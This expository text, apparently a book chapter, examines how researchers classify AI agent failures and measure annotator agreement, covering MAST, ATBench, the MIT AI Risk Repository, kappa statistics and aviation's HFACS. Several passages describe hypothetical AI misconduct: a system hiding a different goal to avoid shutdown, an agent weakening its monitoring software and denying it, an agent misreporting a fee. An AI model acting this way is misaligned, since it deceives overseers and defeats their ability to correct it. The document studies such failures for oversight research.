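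Attributing any goal to a model involves some interpretation. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, another language model, ten example dialogues about sums with two unknown values, in which the model asked the user for each value. When they gave it "6 + 2", it asked, "What's 6?" They describe Gopher as pursuing the goal of asking at least one question before answering, but another researcher might say it was copying the pattern of the examples. Shah and colleagues' definition allows the first description because it does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

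### Labels that need evidence from outside the trace

"Deceptive" is a stronger label because it normally means that a system said something false, had reason to know it was false, and said it in order to mislead. A trace may show that the statement was false, and perhaps that the system had the correct information, but it will rarely show why the system made the statement. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two imaginary systems. One does its task as its designers intended, while the other has a different goal but knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly. Both behave identically during training, so no record of that behaviour, however long, could be used to tell them apart.

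Experiments can supply some of the missing evidence. Developers could rerun the flight booking with a note that the user will see the bill immediately. If the agent now mentions the outage, but left it out when the bill would arrive later, deception becomes more likely. If it writes "no fee" both times, it may have misread the field. Calling an agent "reward-seeking" implies that it acts to obtain whatever earns a high score. To test this, developers must change what earns the score and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Shah and colleagues also suggest examining a model's internal computations, though they warn that a deceptive model might learn to fool those methods too.

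Suppose a developer finds that, during a routine task, one of its agents weakened the software that monitors it and then falsely denied doing so. The agent may have been attacking oversight, or it may have been too persistent about finishing its task. Labels such as "weakened monitoring" and "false denial" would be accurate in either case, so an annotator could record those and list the motive separately as uncertain. Sidhu and colleagues describe an incident taxonomy that similarly marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential".

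### Merging 74 lists of risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository takes its categories from other people's lists. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, searched an academic database and seven preprint servers for documents that classify AI risks, then followed citations and consulted experts. This produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with software that used their earlier decisions to choose which records to show next. They stopped when relevant records stopped appearing, which left 9,343 unscreened. Of the documents found, 43 qualified. Experts and members of the public later recommended 122 more, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74 in the March 2026 version.

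Of the 74 documents, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following citations, and 40 from recommendations, so the selection depends considerably on whom the team consulted and who responded. The team also excluded documents not written in English and lists devoted to a single industry or kind of risk.

Five team members copied out the categories and subcategories in each document, keeping close to the original wording. This gave 1,725 entries, which the team calls risks. Some of them cover the same danger. If twenty documents mention privacy, the repository has at least twenty entries about it.

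To organise the entries, Slattery and colleagues used best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers try to fit their material into an existing taxonomy, change the categories where it does not fit, and repeat. For causes, they started with a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy of ways in which AI could become dangerous. After three rounds, they had a causal taxonomy that records whether a human or an AI system causes a risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment, with an "other" option for each. They classified 1,480 entries (86 per cent) this way. For harms, they started with a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, and ended with seven domains and 24 subdomains, which covered 1,506 entries (87 per cent).

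The first taxonomy clearly shaped the final one. All six of Weidinger's areas became domains, with fairly small changes of name. Slattery and colleagues added subdomains for security attacks and governance failures to these six, and put much of the remaining material in a seventh, "AI system safety, failures and limitations". It contains misaligned goals, unreliable performance, opaque decisions and the welfare of AI systems, which have little in common except that the original taxonomy had no place for them. They acknowledge that the method imposes the "lens" of the first taxonomy on everything that follows. Coding from traces has a comparable problem, since researchers bring their own ideas to the data, but in this case the earlier ideas are published and readers can compare them with the final version.

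The totals reflect what people have written about, so they change as the collection grows, even without new evidence about how dangerous AI systems or humans are. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported that the original repository attributed 51 per cent of risks to AI systems and 34 per cent to humans. That version had about 770 entries from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The current figures are 42 and 38 per cent, which narrows the gap from 17 points to four.

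Some of that change could also come from different coding decisions. A single reviewer classified each entry, discussing it with the team when necessary, and Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would choose the same categories. They avoided one difficulty with traces by coding intent as each document presented it. Intent is plain in a document about criminals who use AI to write scam emails, but not in the flight agent's notes.

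Merging lists reveals gaps in the individual ones. The average document covers only eight of the 24 subdomains. Risks from interactions between several AI systems appear in 7 per cent of documents, so a company that relied on one published list would probably overlook those risks.

### When several teams find the same categories

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) took every category of observed failure named in 27 papers on AI agents, more than sixty in all, and grouped them into six clusters: errors in using tools, planning failures, deterioration over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, safety and security failures, and flaws in the benchmarks themselves, which are not agent failures.

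Albayaydh and colleagues argue that the clusters are valid because several of the original papers draw similar distinctions, even though unrelated teams did the annotation. They consider this better evidence than any one team's internal consistency. The argument is reasonable in principle, because boundaries are less likely to be one team's invention if teams with different data and assumptions all draw them.

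The teams were only partly independent. They had separate annotators, but they chose their subjects in advance. A team that studies tool use will produce a list of tool errors, and two such lists will overlap. Most of the agents also repeat the same loop of reasoning, acting and observing the result, so researchers would tend to find errors at the same steps. This shared design may be a good reason for the lists to agree, but it makes the agreement less surprising.

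The search for papers also helped determine the clusters. Albayaydh and colleagues looked for work in five areas: tool use; web navigation and computer use; planning; multi-agent coordination and long tasks; and safety and security. They also included papers on whether benchmarks are valid. Apart from web navigation, all of these subjects reappear among the six clusters. Only two of the 27 papers focus mainly on coordination and only two on safety and security, so those clusters can show little convergence.

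Some of the agreement came from merging categories. The ToolScan benchmark has a category for invented function names, and the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard reports incorrect numbers of function calls. Albayaydh and colleagues merged the two as failures to identify the right tool. But an agent that calls a suitable tool three times instead of twice has identified it correctly. After such merging, the source papers' categories will seem to agree with the clusters, because the researchers built the clusters from them.

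At least one of the matches looks mistaken. Albayaydh and colleagues write that the three groups in MAST correspond closely to their clusters for coordination and for benchmark validity. MAST's verification group covers agents that fail to check their work, while the benchmark cluster covers leaked solutions and weak tests. The names are similar, but an agent could check its work perfectly on a badly flawed benchmark.

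Albayaydh and colleagues accept that another team might draw the boundaries differently. A second team could test this by grouping the same sixty categories without seeing the six clusters. A harder test would be to label one set of traces with two of the original lists, such as ToolScan's seven tool errors and a separate four-category list for web tools. If the lists converge, failures that share a label on the longer list should mostly share one on the shorter list. Until someone does this, the synthesis supports only the more modest conclusion that inventing tool names and arguments is not peculiar to one benchmark, since several teams have seen agents do it.

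### Several axes in place of one list

Merged lists often mix different kinds of category, such as causes, behaviours and harms. The same trace can then fit under prompt injection (a cause, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads), unauthorised disclosure (a behaviour) and loss of privacy (a harm).

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates these levels by classifying unsafe events on three axes: risk source (8 categories), failure mode (14) and real-world harm (10). Annotators give each unsafe trace one label per axis, choosing the earliest factor that made the situation unsafe, the main unsafe behaviour and the main consequence. The categories allow 1,120 combinations, but ATBench has 497 unsafe traces, so at least 623 combinations have no example.

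In the flight case, the risk source would be faulty feedback from a tool and the harm would be financial. The failure mode is harder to choose because the taxonomy has one mode for failing to validate a tool's output and another for giving misleading or unverified information, and the agent did both. Annotators have to select the one that is more central to the chain of causes. The axes can also overlap. One group of risk sources covers the agent's own faulty logic, so if the agent had misread a correct fee, its mistake could be both the risk source and the failure mode.

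Li and colleagues also used the axes to produce the traces. They picked a combination of categories and had language models write a trace to match it. Human reviewers then checked the whole set and made 165 corrections to the detailed labels, affecting 129 of the unsafe traces, or about a quarter. So reviewers did not always see the failure that the researchers had specified. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 identified the risk source in 33.6 per cent of unsafe traces and the harm in 30.2 per cent, but the failure mode in only 13.5 per cent, about twice what random guessing among 14 categories would give. It is unclear how much of this low score is due to the model and how much to indistinct definitions. Because the researchers chose which failures to include, the traces cannot show whether these 14 modes are the ones that agents commonly exhibit.

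A fixed list can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that if a taxonomy of AI methods had been written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other". *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) deals with new kinds of agent by keeping ATBench's three axes and adding categories within them, such as "approval bypass" for agents that need permission before acting. However, annotators may use the new category for cases they would previously have called over-privileged actions, so a fall in the older category's count would not mean that agents had improved.

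In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) combined an engineering method with earlier papers to classify failures on tasks with many dependent steps. The method is failure mode and effects analysis, the family that includes the 1980 military standard. The car industry's version distinguishes flaws in a product's design from flaws in how it is made. Wang and colleagues adapted this distinction to agents, then developed seven categories by coding descriptions of failures in the literature. The four process-level categories are missing a change in the environment, misunderstanding an instruction, planning badly, and letting earlier mistakes accumulate. The three design-level categories are limited memory, "catastrophic forgetting" of a constraint, and false assumptions. The analogy with manufacturing is loose, because an agent's process-level failures happen while it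 is being used, not while it is being built.

An annotator may give one trace several of these labels, so there is no need to choose a primary failure. Choosing between labels may still require information that the trace doesn't contain. If an agent ignores a rule that is still in the text available to the model, the failure is labelled catastrophic forgetting. If the software has dropped the rule to save space, the failure is labelled limited memory. An annotator who sees only the agent's actions cannot tell which happened.

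The two levels are no easier to separate. Wang and colleagues attribute 72.5 per cent of failures to the process and 27.5 per cent to the design, but they use almost the same example for both. A robot has to put a block in a bowl of a different colour, but puts it in one of the same colour. They class this as an instruction failure, at the process level, if the robot failed to interpret the word "mismatching", and as a false assumption, at the design level, if it assumed that the task was the more common one of matching colours. The annotator sees the same result in both cases, such as a red block in a red bowl.

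## Measuring whether annotators agree

A misread instruction and a false assumption can look identical in a trace, so two annotators may label the same failure differently. Researchers check how often this happens by having people label the same traces separately and comparing the results. Ross, Wallace and Davies (2004), in *Measurement issues in taxonomic reliability*, discuss this check for schemes that classify safety events. They argue that users' ability to agree on which codes apply limits how useful such a scheme can be.

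Annotators' labels have to be compared trace by trace. Two annotators could each file ten of 20 traces under "missing check" without choosing any of the same traces, and their totals would still match. This is one reason to be wary of correlations between annotators' totals. Ross and colleagues list the use of correlations as one of the problem areas in measuring reliability.

### Correcting for chance

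The simplest score is raw agreement, the share of traces that both annotators label the same way. It can be high even if both annotators label at random. Suppose each annotator randomly picks 10 per cent of traces and marks a failure mode as present in them. They will both mark it present in 1 per cent of traces (0.1 × 0.1) and both mark it absent in 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), so they will agree on 82 per cent.

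The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to correct for this. The 82 per cent is the expected agreement. Subtracting it from the observed agreement gives what the annotators achieved beyond chance, and subtracting it from 1 gives the most they could have achieved. Kappa is the first figure divided by the second:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

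If the two annotators agreed on 91 per cent of traces, kappa would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5, which is half of the possible improvement over chance. A negative kappa means they agreed less often than chance would predict. With more than two categories, expected agreement is calculated by multiplying the two annotators' rates of use for each category and adding the results.

The same raw agreement can produce different kappas. In *Hippo* (2026), two people judged whether 200 apparent successes by web-browsing agents were genuine or lucky. They agreed on 195, or 97.5 per cent. About half the sample were suspected lucky successes, so the agreement expected by chance was about 50 per cent and kappa was 0.95. If only 5 per cent of the successes had been lucky, the same 195 agreements would have given a kappa of about 0.74. Comparing kappas from two studies can therefore mislead if failures were common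 in one sample and rare in the other.

### How easy rejections hide a bad category

In a multi-label scheme, annotators in effect answer yes or no for every category on every trace. In a hypothetical example, annotators A and B label 20 traces with ten categories, so each makes 200 decisions. The table shows their answers for all ten categories together, for "missing check" alone, and for the other nine.

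| | Both say yes | Only A says yes | Only B says yes | Both say no | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten categories | 16 | 4 | 4 | 176 | 0.78 |
| "Missing check" | 2 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 0.20 |
| The other nine | 14 | 1 | 1 | 164 | 0.93 |

Across all ten categories, the annotators agree on 192 of 200 decisions, or 96 per cent. Each says yes 10 per cent of the time, so expected agreement is 82 per cent and kappa is 0.14 / 0.18, or 0.78. For the "missing check" category alone, they agree on 14 of 20 traces, or 70 per cent. Each says yes to a quarter of the traces, so expected agreement is 62.5 per cent and kappa is 0.075 / 0.375, or 0.20.

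"Missing check" accounts for six of the eight disagreements. At least one annotator found it in eight traces, but both found it in only two. Readers could not learn this from a paper that reported only the pooled kappa of 0.78, and a developer might spend a month adding checks because of a count that another annotator would have based on mostly different traces.

An extreme case shows how much easy rejections can raise pooled kappa. Suppose two annotators check 20 items against ten categories. Nine of the categories never apply, and both annotators always reject them. For the tenth, each annotator tosses a coin. On average, they will both say yes five times, disagree ten times and both say no 185 times. Their shared knowledge of which categories are rare brings the pooled kappa to 0.47, even though they have no agreement beyond chance on the only category they ever use.

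*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines ChatGPT conversations in which something went wrong but the user gave no sign of noticing, and sorts these failures into eight types. Two language models labelled 10,000 transcripts, with a pooled kappa of 0.81. The kappas for individual labels averaged only 0.60, or 0.67 without a stray label that scored zero and is not one of the eight types. The eight types' lowest kappa was 0.32, for "the drift", in which a conversation loses its connection to the user's original goal, although the models agreed on it in 94 per cent of cases. If both models used the label equally often, these figures imply that they agreed on only about a fifth of the transcripts to which at least one of them gave this label.

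Potts and Sudhof give more weight to raw agreement because they want to study broad patterns rather than individual transcripts. This is defensible for a common type of failure, but nearly all of the 94 per cent agreement on the drift comes from transcripts that neither model marked.

Publishing a score for each label avoids the problem. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) does this for a scheme that labels the actions of tool-using agents, measuring overlap instead of kappa. Overall overlap is about 0.98, but one label scores 0.82 and accounts for half of the mismatches. Three labels appeared only once in each of the two sets of annotations, so even a perfect score for them would be weak evidence of agreement. Pooled scores have also hidden weak categories in aviation accident coding.

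### Other scores and their names

Cohen's kappa applies to two annotators. In 1971, the statistician Joseph Fleiss published a version for larger groups. For each trace, it calculates the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two annotators say yes and a third says no, one of the three pairs agrees, a share of one third. Fleiss' kappa averages these shares and estimates chance agreement from everyone's labels combined. Different people can label different traces, as long as each trace has the same number of annotators.

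Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It still works when some annotators have skipped some traces, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. On a severity scale, for instance, confusing "minor" with "catastrophic" can count for more than confusing "minor" with "moderate". Alpha also corrects for small samples.

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 because kappa can be very low when raw agreement is high and one answer dominates. AC1 assumes that annotators guess only on some cases, and so attributes much less of their agreement to chance. For "missing check", expected agreement falls from 62.5 to 37.5 per cent. The scores for the same 20 traces are then:

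| Score | "Missing check" |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.20 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.20 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.22 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.52 |

AC1 can be too high when failures are rare. If two annotators each mark a failure in one trace out of 20, but choose different traces, AC1 is 0.89 and Cohen's kappa is −0.05. A researcher who wants to know whether annotators can find a rare failure should probably look at the four counts before any of these scores.

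Papers often translate the number into a phrase such as "substantial agreement". The usual source is a 1977 article by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who used "substantial" for kappas from 0.61 to 0.80 and "almost perfect" for anything higher. They called these divisions "clearly arbitrary". The pooled 0.78 in the example is "substantial" on their scale but only "moderate" in Mary McHugh's *Interrater reliability* (2012), while Krippendorff recommends drawing only tentative conclusions from an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8. None of these scales accounts for how the labels will be used. An agreement score of 0.7 may be good enough to show that one model invents facts far more often than another, but not to decide which incidents a company must report by law.

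### Reading MAST's 0.88

MAST's agreement score of 0.88 comes from only ten traces. If these were typical of the wider dataset, together they had about 25 failure labels, or fewer than two on average for each of the 14 failure modes. Some modes may not have occurred at all, and for those the score would reflect only the annotators' ability to recognise that the mode was absent.

With ten traces and 14 modes, each annotator makes 140 yes-or-no decisions. If the team pooled all of them, a kappa of 0.88 would correspond to roughly five disagreements between two annotators. Those could be spread across several modes or all concern a single mode, in which case the two annotators would have agreed about that mode in only half of the traces. Readers can't tell from the score how the disagreements were distributed, or whether the team pooled the decisions or averaged the scores of separate modes.

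The team used Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators, but three people labelled these traces. The usual solution is to calculate kappa for each pair and average the results. That is reasonable, although an average can hide one annotator who often differs from the other two.

The timing matters more, because the three annotators had just revised the definitions together and could draw on their memory of that discussion, which nobody else has. Their first score, 0.24, came before the discussion but also used worse definitions. The rise to 0.92 in the next round therefore reflects both better definitions and better mutual understanding among the annotators, and there is no way to tell how much each contributed. The 0.88 is decent evidence that these three people could apply the final list consistently to similar traces soon afterwards, but weak evidence that another team could do so with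 the published definitions.

### Agreement before, after and without discussion

Annotators can reach any level of agreement they want by discussing their labels, so only scores from before the discussion measure reliability. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators identified the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Krippendorff's alpha for their independent labels was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then reviewed uncertain cases together and checked one another's work until every final label was unanimous, which gives other researchers one usable answer per trace. Early scores can be much lower than these. One taxonomy of agentic-workflow failures started at 0.3 to 0.4.

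Recent studies of AI failures report kappas from 0.23 to 1.00. The lowest is from *BenchTrace* (2026), in which two language models labelled failures in six kinds of task. The highest is from *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a study of incidents in which monitoring often failed to reveal that an AI system had gone wrong. Two studies with human annotators fall in between. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classified the failures of agents that carry out whole scientific projects, and *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified breakdowns in a Microsoft service that runs AI models.

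| Work | Annotators | Items labelled | Kappa | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bajaj | The author and one newcomer | 20 incidents | 1.00 | Newcomer had only the class definitions |
| *AgentRx* | Three people | 30 traces | 0.87 to 0.93 per pair | Shared guidelines |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Engineers | 31 incidents | 0.89 | Pilot round, then revised rules |
| Fei and colleagues | Three experts | 50 traces | 0.85 | Five rounds with revisions |
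| *BenchTrace* | Two language models | Matched failures from six tasks | 0.23 to 0.64 per task | Written guidelines and draft labels |

The number and kind of categories explain some of this spread. Ranganathan and colleagues used four categories, including "infrastructure failures", while Fei and colleagues used 45. *BenchTrace* attributes its poor scores on two tasks to those tasks' more complex sets of failure modes. Its scores cover only failures that both models found and placed at roughly the same steps, so they exclude disagreements about whether a failure occurred. The models often labelled even these failures differently.

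*AgentRx* reports agreement among three annotators more transparently than MAST does, giving the kappa for each pair (0.93, 0.87 and 0.90). These average 0.90, although the paper prints 0.89. For each trace, the annotators chose one of nine categories for the critical failure, which is the first failure from which the agent never recovered. Because each trace has only one critical-failure label, easy agreement that a category doesn't apply can't inflate the score as it can in a multi-label scheme.

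The choice of traces is a weakness, however, because all 30 came from the three settings that the researchers had used to build the taxonomy: shop assistance, cloud incidents, and general web and file tasks. The agreement study included none of the 45 traces from other sources that they later labelled without changing the definitions. The sample also couldn't test agreement on "invalid invocation", the label for a badly formed tool call, because this was not the critical failure in any of the 125 traces from the three original settings. The high average therefore gives no reason to trust annotators who use that label on another system.

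Repeated revision makes a final agreement score harder to interpret. Fei and colleagues reached 0.85 in the fifth round, after experts had added, merged and clarified categories. If the same 50 traces were used in every round, the experts would have known the difficult ones well by the end. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that agreement was higher for failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the report, than for those that require a judgement about the agent's self-monitoring. Their main conclusion, that agents lack a "metacognitive loop" for checking and questioning their own work, probably depends in part on these less reliable labels.

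*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) makes agreement an explicit target. Four language models label five traces and deliberate over the results. If their average pairwise kappa is below 0.75, the system merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again, for up to five rounds. It stops as soon as both agreement and coverage are high enough. A taxonomy with a 20 per cent chance of passing on any five traces would have a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five rounds, even if the edits didn't improve it at all. Edits can also raise the score without improving the taxonomy, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Merging two categories that annotators confuse always removes the confusion between them, even if developers needed the distinction. Testing the finished taxonomy on new traces would correct for the repeated attempts, but not for unhelpful merging.

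Chance can strongly affect agreement scores from small samples. Ranganathan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.00. Their annotators agreed on about 90 per cent of 31 incidents, so the score depends on two or three disagreements. Papers on failure taxonomies seldom report such an interval, although many have no more data than this.

### What a newcomer can do with the codebook

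The best test of whether other teams can use a taxonomy is to give the codebook to someone who did not help write it, because the codebook is all those teams will have. Bajaj ran this test after labelling 50 incidents using six classes, including "model drift", "infrastructure" and "safety and compliance". An engineer at Meta labelled 20 of the same incidents using only the class definitions and incident descriptions, without seeing worked examples or discussing Bajaj's labels with her. The two agreed on all 20, which gives a perfect kappa. Expected agreement was 0.21, so chance explains little of this result.

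The design is better than that of most studies with lower scores, but 20 incidents can't establish perfect reliability. Two annotators who disagree on 14 per cent of such incidents, which would mean a kappa of about 0.82, would still have about a 5 per cent chance of agreeing on 20 in a row. The sample also contained no "operational" failures, one of the six classes, because all of Bajaj's examples of that class were synthetic. The newcomer, an engineer, had written a paper on AI failures that Bajaj cites, a connection she discloses. Someone who has thought about the same subject may fill gaps in a definition the same way its author would.

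Four incidents were hard to place. Two involved invented legal advice or citations, which could count as model drift because of how they arose or as safety and compliance because of their legal consequences. Both annotators classified them by their consequences. The third was an error by a Waymo vehicle, which both classified as an evaluation failure because, according to the description, a gap in testing caused it. The fourth was a slowdown of Amazon's Alexa, which both attributed to infrastructure although the slow recovery suggested a monitoring problem. Writing these decisions down as rules would help anyone adopting the taxonomy, since a third annotator might classify incidents by how they arose.

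### Why many qualitative researchers reject agreement scores

Many qualitative researchers think it is a mistake to score agreement while categories are still taking shape. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, psychologists who developed reflexive thematic analysis, defend this position in *One size fits all?* (2021). Agreement scores assume that the data have one correct reading and that differences between coders are errors. Reflexive analysis treats coding as interpretation and the researcher's perspective as a resource, so a second coder who reads a passage differently may have noticed something worth keeping. On this view, a high score might show only that two people have learned to read the same way.

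A team under pressure to agree will also tend to keep categories that anyone can spot. It will keep "Tool call returned an error" through every round, but it may drop "Acted as though the user had consented" because that category takes judgement and annotators keep arguing about it, even if it describes the more serious failure. The MAST team deleted and merged failure modes after its first round, and nobody outside the team can tell whether it lost anything valuable.

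Failure taxonomies are nearly always used to produce numbers, such as MAST's share for "incorrect verification", and readers need to know whether other annotators would have obtained similar figures. Unreliable labels can also distort comparisons. Suppose a failure occurs in 40 per cent of one model's traces and 10 per cent of another's. If annotators catch 70 per cent of real cases and wrongly mark 10 per cent of the rest, they will report rates of 34 and 16 per cent. The gap between the models shrinks from 30 points to 18, and collecting more traces won't correct this.

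I find... 

A coding memo records one researcher's reading of a trace, but a published failure rate shouldn't depend on one person's reading, because other people will use it to compare models and choose repairs. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2019), by Nora McDonald, Sarita Schoenebeck and Andrea Forte, similarly argues that the need for agreement scores depends on the purpose of the coding.

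The MAST team used agreement scores to revise its list of categories and also presented them as evidence that the list was reliable. A team can separate these uses by developing its categories without scoring agreement, freezing the codebook, and then asking new annotators to label new traces. This takes more annotation time, since *AgentRx* reports that annotators needed 20 minutes or more for a typical trace. But at 20 minutes per trace, two new annotators could each label 50 traces in a combined total of about 33 hours.

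### Agreement without validity

Annotators can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Under one rule in Ranganathan and colleagues, when an incident had several causes, engineers chose the one that appeared earliest in the incident summary. Two engineers who follow this rule will usually agree, but their label depends on which cause the writer of the summary mentioned first. If the writer began with a server timeout and mentioned the faulty configuration that caused it two sentences later, both engineers would file the incident under the timeout.

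Potts and Sudhof tested several ways of presenting the same conversations to their two language models. When the models read the transcripts, the pooled kappa for the failure types was 0.52. When they read only a short report listing signals such as "factual error" or "user expresses frustration", it was 0.81. With both the report and the transcript, it was 0.68. The researchers chose the reports alone because they produced the highest agreement.

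The same models, together with a third, had produced the signals in those reports by reading the transcripts, and they had often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.49 for "factual error". Kappa for "the confidence trap", in which the AI confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it, was 0.51 with the transcripts and 0.92 with the reports. Agreement rose because both models were reading the same report, which already combined their earlier judgements, and not because they had become better at recognising wrong answers. Condensing a long conversation may still remove distractions and improve the labels, but somebody would have to check a sample of answers against the facts to find out, since the higher kappa isn't evidence of it.

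### When disagreement is information

Annotators disagree for different reasons, which call for different responses. A tired annotator may miss a line in a long trace. Having the same person relabel some traces a few weeks later gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. If annotators are consistent with themselves but not with one another, more care won't resolve the disagreement.

Annotators may disagree because the definitions overlap. In Potts and Sudhof, "the silent mismatch" covers an AI that addresses a different goal from the one the user intended, and "the drift" includes an AI that suddenly addresses "a different but related topic". In the 63 per cent of their transcripts that contain only one question and one answer, annotators probably could not reliably tell the two apart. A low kappa for the drift is therefore useful evidence that its boundary is unclear. Researchers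 can respond by writing a clearer rule, as *Repair or Resample?* (2026) did when one category had a kappa of 0.37.

Sometimes annotators disagree because the trace doesn't contain enough evidence to settle the label. In *Canonical Procedural Actions*, the two sets of labels matched on all 185 actions that were tied to a tool call, and every mismatch concerned a message. The trace records tool calls directly, but annotators often have to interpret the purpose of a message. Likewise, if the flight agent writes "no fee applies" in its notes after an empty reply, one annotator may label this a misreading and another an invention. Forcing them to agree would produce a single label without adding any evidence about which error occurred.

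Annotators may also hold different standards for how an agent should work, as the experts who marked steps for MP-Bench apparently did. A developer can learn from their disagreement that the agent's instructions left the right approach open. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argue in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that this kind of disagreement is informative, and that reducing it to one correct answer discards the information. A dataset that keeps each annotator's label and reason lets later researchers separate clear failures from disputed ones. If three annotators split two to one on 30 per cent of the failures in a category, its published rate should come with a range, from the rate if none of the disputed cases belong there to the rate if all of them do.

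## How classification schemes in aviation, software and computer security fared

Accident investigators, software engineers and computer security researchers have argued about failure taxonomies for decades, and some have tested them with far more annotators than AI researchers have. MAST's agreement score comes from three annotators, while two tests of an aviation accident taxonomy each had more than 120.

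### Aviation accidents

That taxonomy is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts the human causes of accidents. Its developers, Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), wrote in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* that human error contributes to 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents. They compared an investigator who wrote only "pilot error" to a doctor who told patients only that they were sick.

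Shappell and Wiegmann based the levels of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) on a model by the psychologist James Reason. The model represents an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The last slice contains active failures, which are the mistakes of the people at the controls. The earlier slices contain latent failures, such as poor training, which may go unnoticed for years. Reason's theory didn't specify what the holes were, so Shappell and Wiegmann worked out the categories largely from records of more than 300 naval accidents, and later refined them with army, air force and civilian data.

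| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The pilot stops scanning the instruments |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The crew are tired and don't tell each other what they see |
| Unsafe supervision | A supervisor pairs two inexperienced pilots for a night flight in bad weather |
| Organizational influences | Budget cuts reduce training and flying time |

The four levels contain 19 categories, and one accident can have causes at every level. The unsafe acts include skill-based errors, which are slips in well-practised actions, and decision errors, in which the crew carry out a bad plan as intended. Forgetting an item on a checklist is a skill-based error, while misdiagnosing an emergency and following the wrong checklist is a decision error. If an investigator knows only that the crew missed a step, either category could be right.

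Critics complained that 19 categories were too coarse to identify specific problems or suggest remedies. The US Department of Defense therefore produced its own version, DoD-HFACS, with 147 detailed "nanocodes" such as "checklist error" and "breakdown in visual scan". All the armed services agreed to use it in 2005.

*HFACS with an additional level of granularity* (O'Connor, 2008) reports the first published test of this version. O'Connor asked 123 naval aviators, who were training as safety officers and had practised with the codes for two hours, to find the human causes of a real accident. Fifty-eight read about an aeroplane accident and 65 about a helicopter accident. For each code, O'Connor compared the spread of their yes-or-no answers with the spread expected from random answers, and treated a score of 0.6 as acceptable.

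For the aeroplane accident, at least half of the aviators selected each of seven codes, but none of these codes scored above 0.29 for agreement. For the helicopter accident, the highest score among the codes most aviators selected was 0.56. Agreement was much better on the codes most aviators rejected, of which 72 per cent passed for the aeroplane accident and 88 per cent for the helicopter accident.

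The scoring exaggerates this contrast somewhat. A code reaches 0.6 only if about 89 per cent of people give the same answer, so a code fails if 85 per cent select it but passes as a successful rejection if 10 per cent do. But the aviators also agreed poorly with two experts, who had settled on 47 codes across the two accidents. The aviators matched the experts significantly more often than chance on 15 of these codes, significantly less often on 17, and at a rate indistinguishable from chance on the other 15.

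Overlapping codes probably explain part of this. The experts gave the helicopter accident six codes from one category: emotional state, personality style, overconfidence, "pressing", complacency and overaggressiveness. About 86 per cent of aviators chose overconfidence, but only 31 per cent chose pressing. An aviator who stopped after one or two of these may have understood the pilot's behaviour as well as the experts did. O'Connor concluded that the system needed fewer codes, clearer boundaries between them and better training.

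### The dispute over HFACS

In *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) reviewed the evidence on a taxonomy that Wiegmann and Shappell had created. They found 14 papers with data on reliability and reported that most showed acceptable levels. Agreement was higher when coders had more training and when researchers had changed the original framework less.

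Burnham (2017), of the Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter to the journal. Three of the papers that the review counted as "reliable" had tested the nanocodes, and their authors attributed the good overall scores to "the high reliability in rejecting nanocodes that clearly did not apply". By Burnham's count, only six of the 14 papers set out to test agreement between coders, and five of those six found it inadequate. Of the three that did not test nanocodes, two reported poor reliability and the third had only two coders.

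Shappell replied that nanocodes "are not HFACS". He argued that each organisation writes its own, so their failure is weak evidence about the 19 HFACS categories. He listed other possible reasons for poor scores: untrained coders, altered frameworks, small numbers of accidents, and two-step tasks in which coders had to identify the causes before classifying them.

Burnham was right that easy rejections raised the nanocodes' overall scores, as they can with pooled kappas. Shappell's distinction is also fair, but it supports a taxonomy that the armed services had already found too coarse for their purposes. They wanted more detail, but their coders couldn't apply the more detailed codes consistently.

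Burnham reports that the US Air Force stopped coding less severe (Class C and D) ground mishaps on 1 October 2015 because DoD-HFACS was unreliable. Shappell thought it "imprudent" to discard the whole framework when the Air Force could have cut the number of nanocodes.

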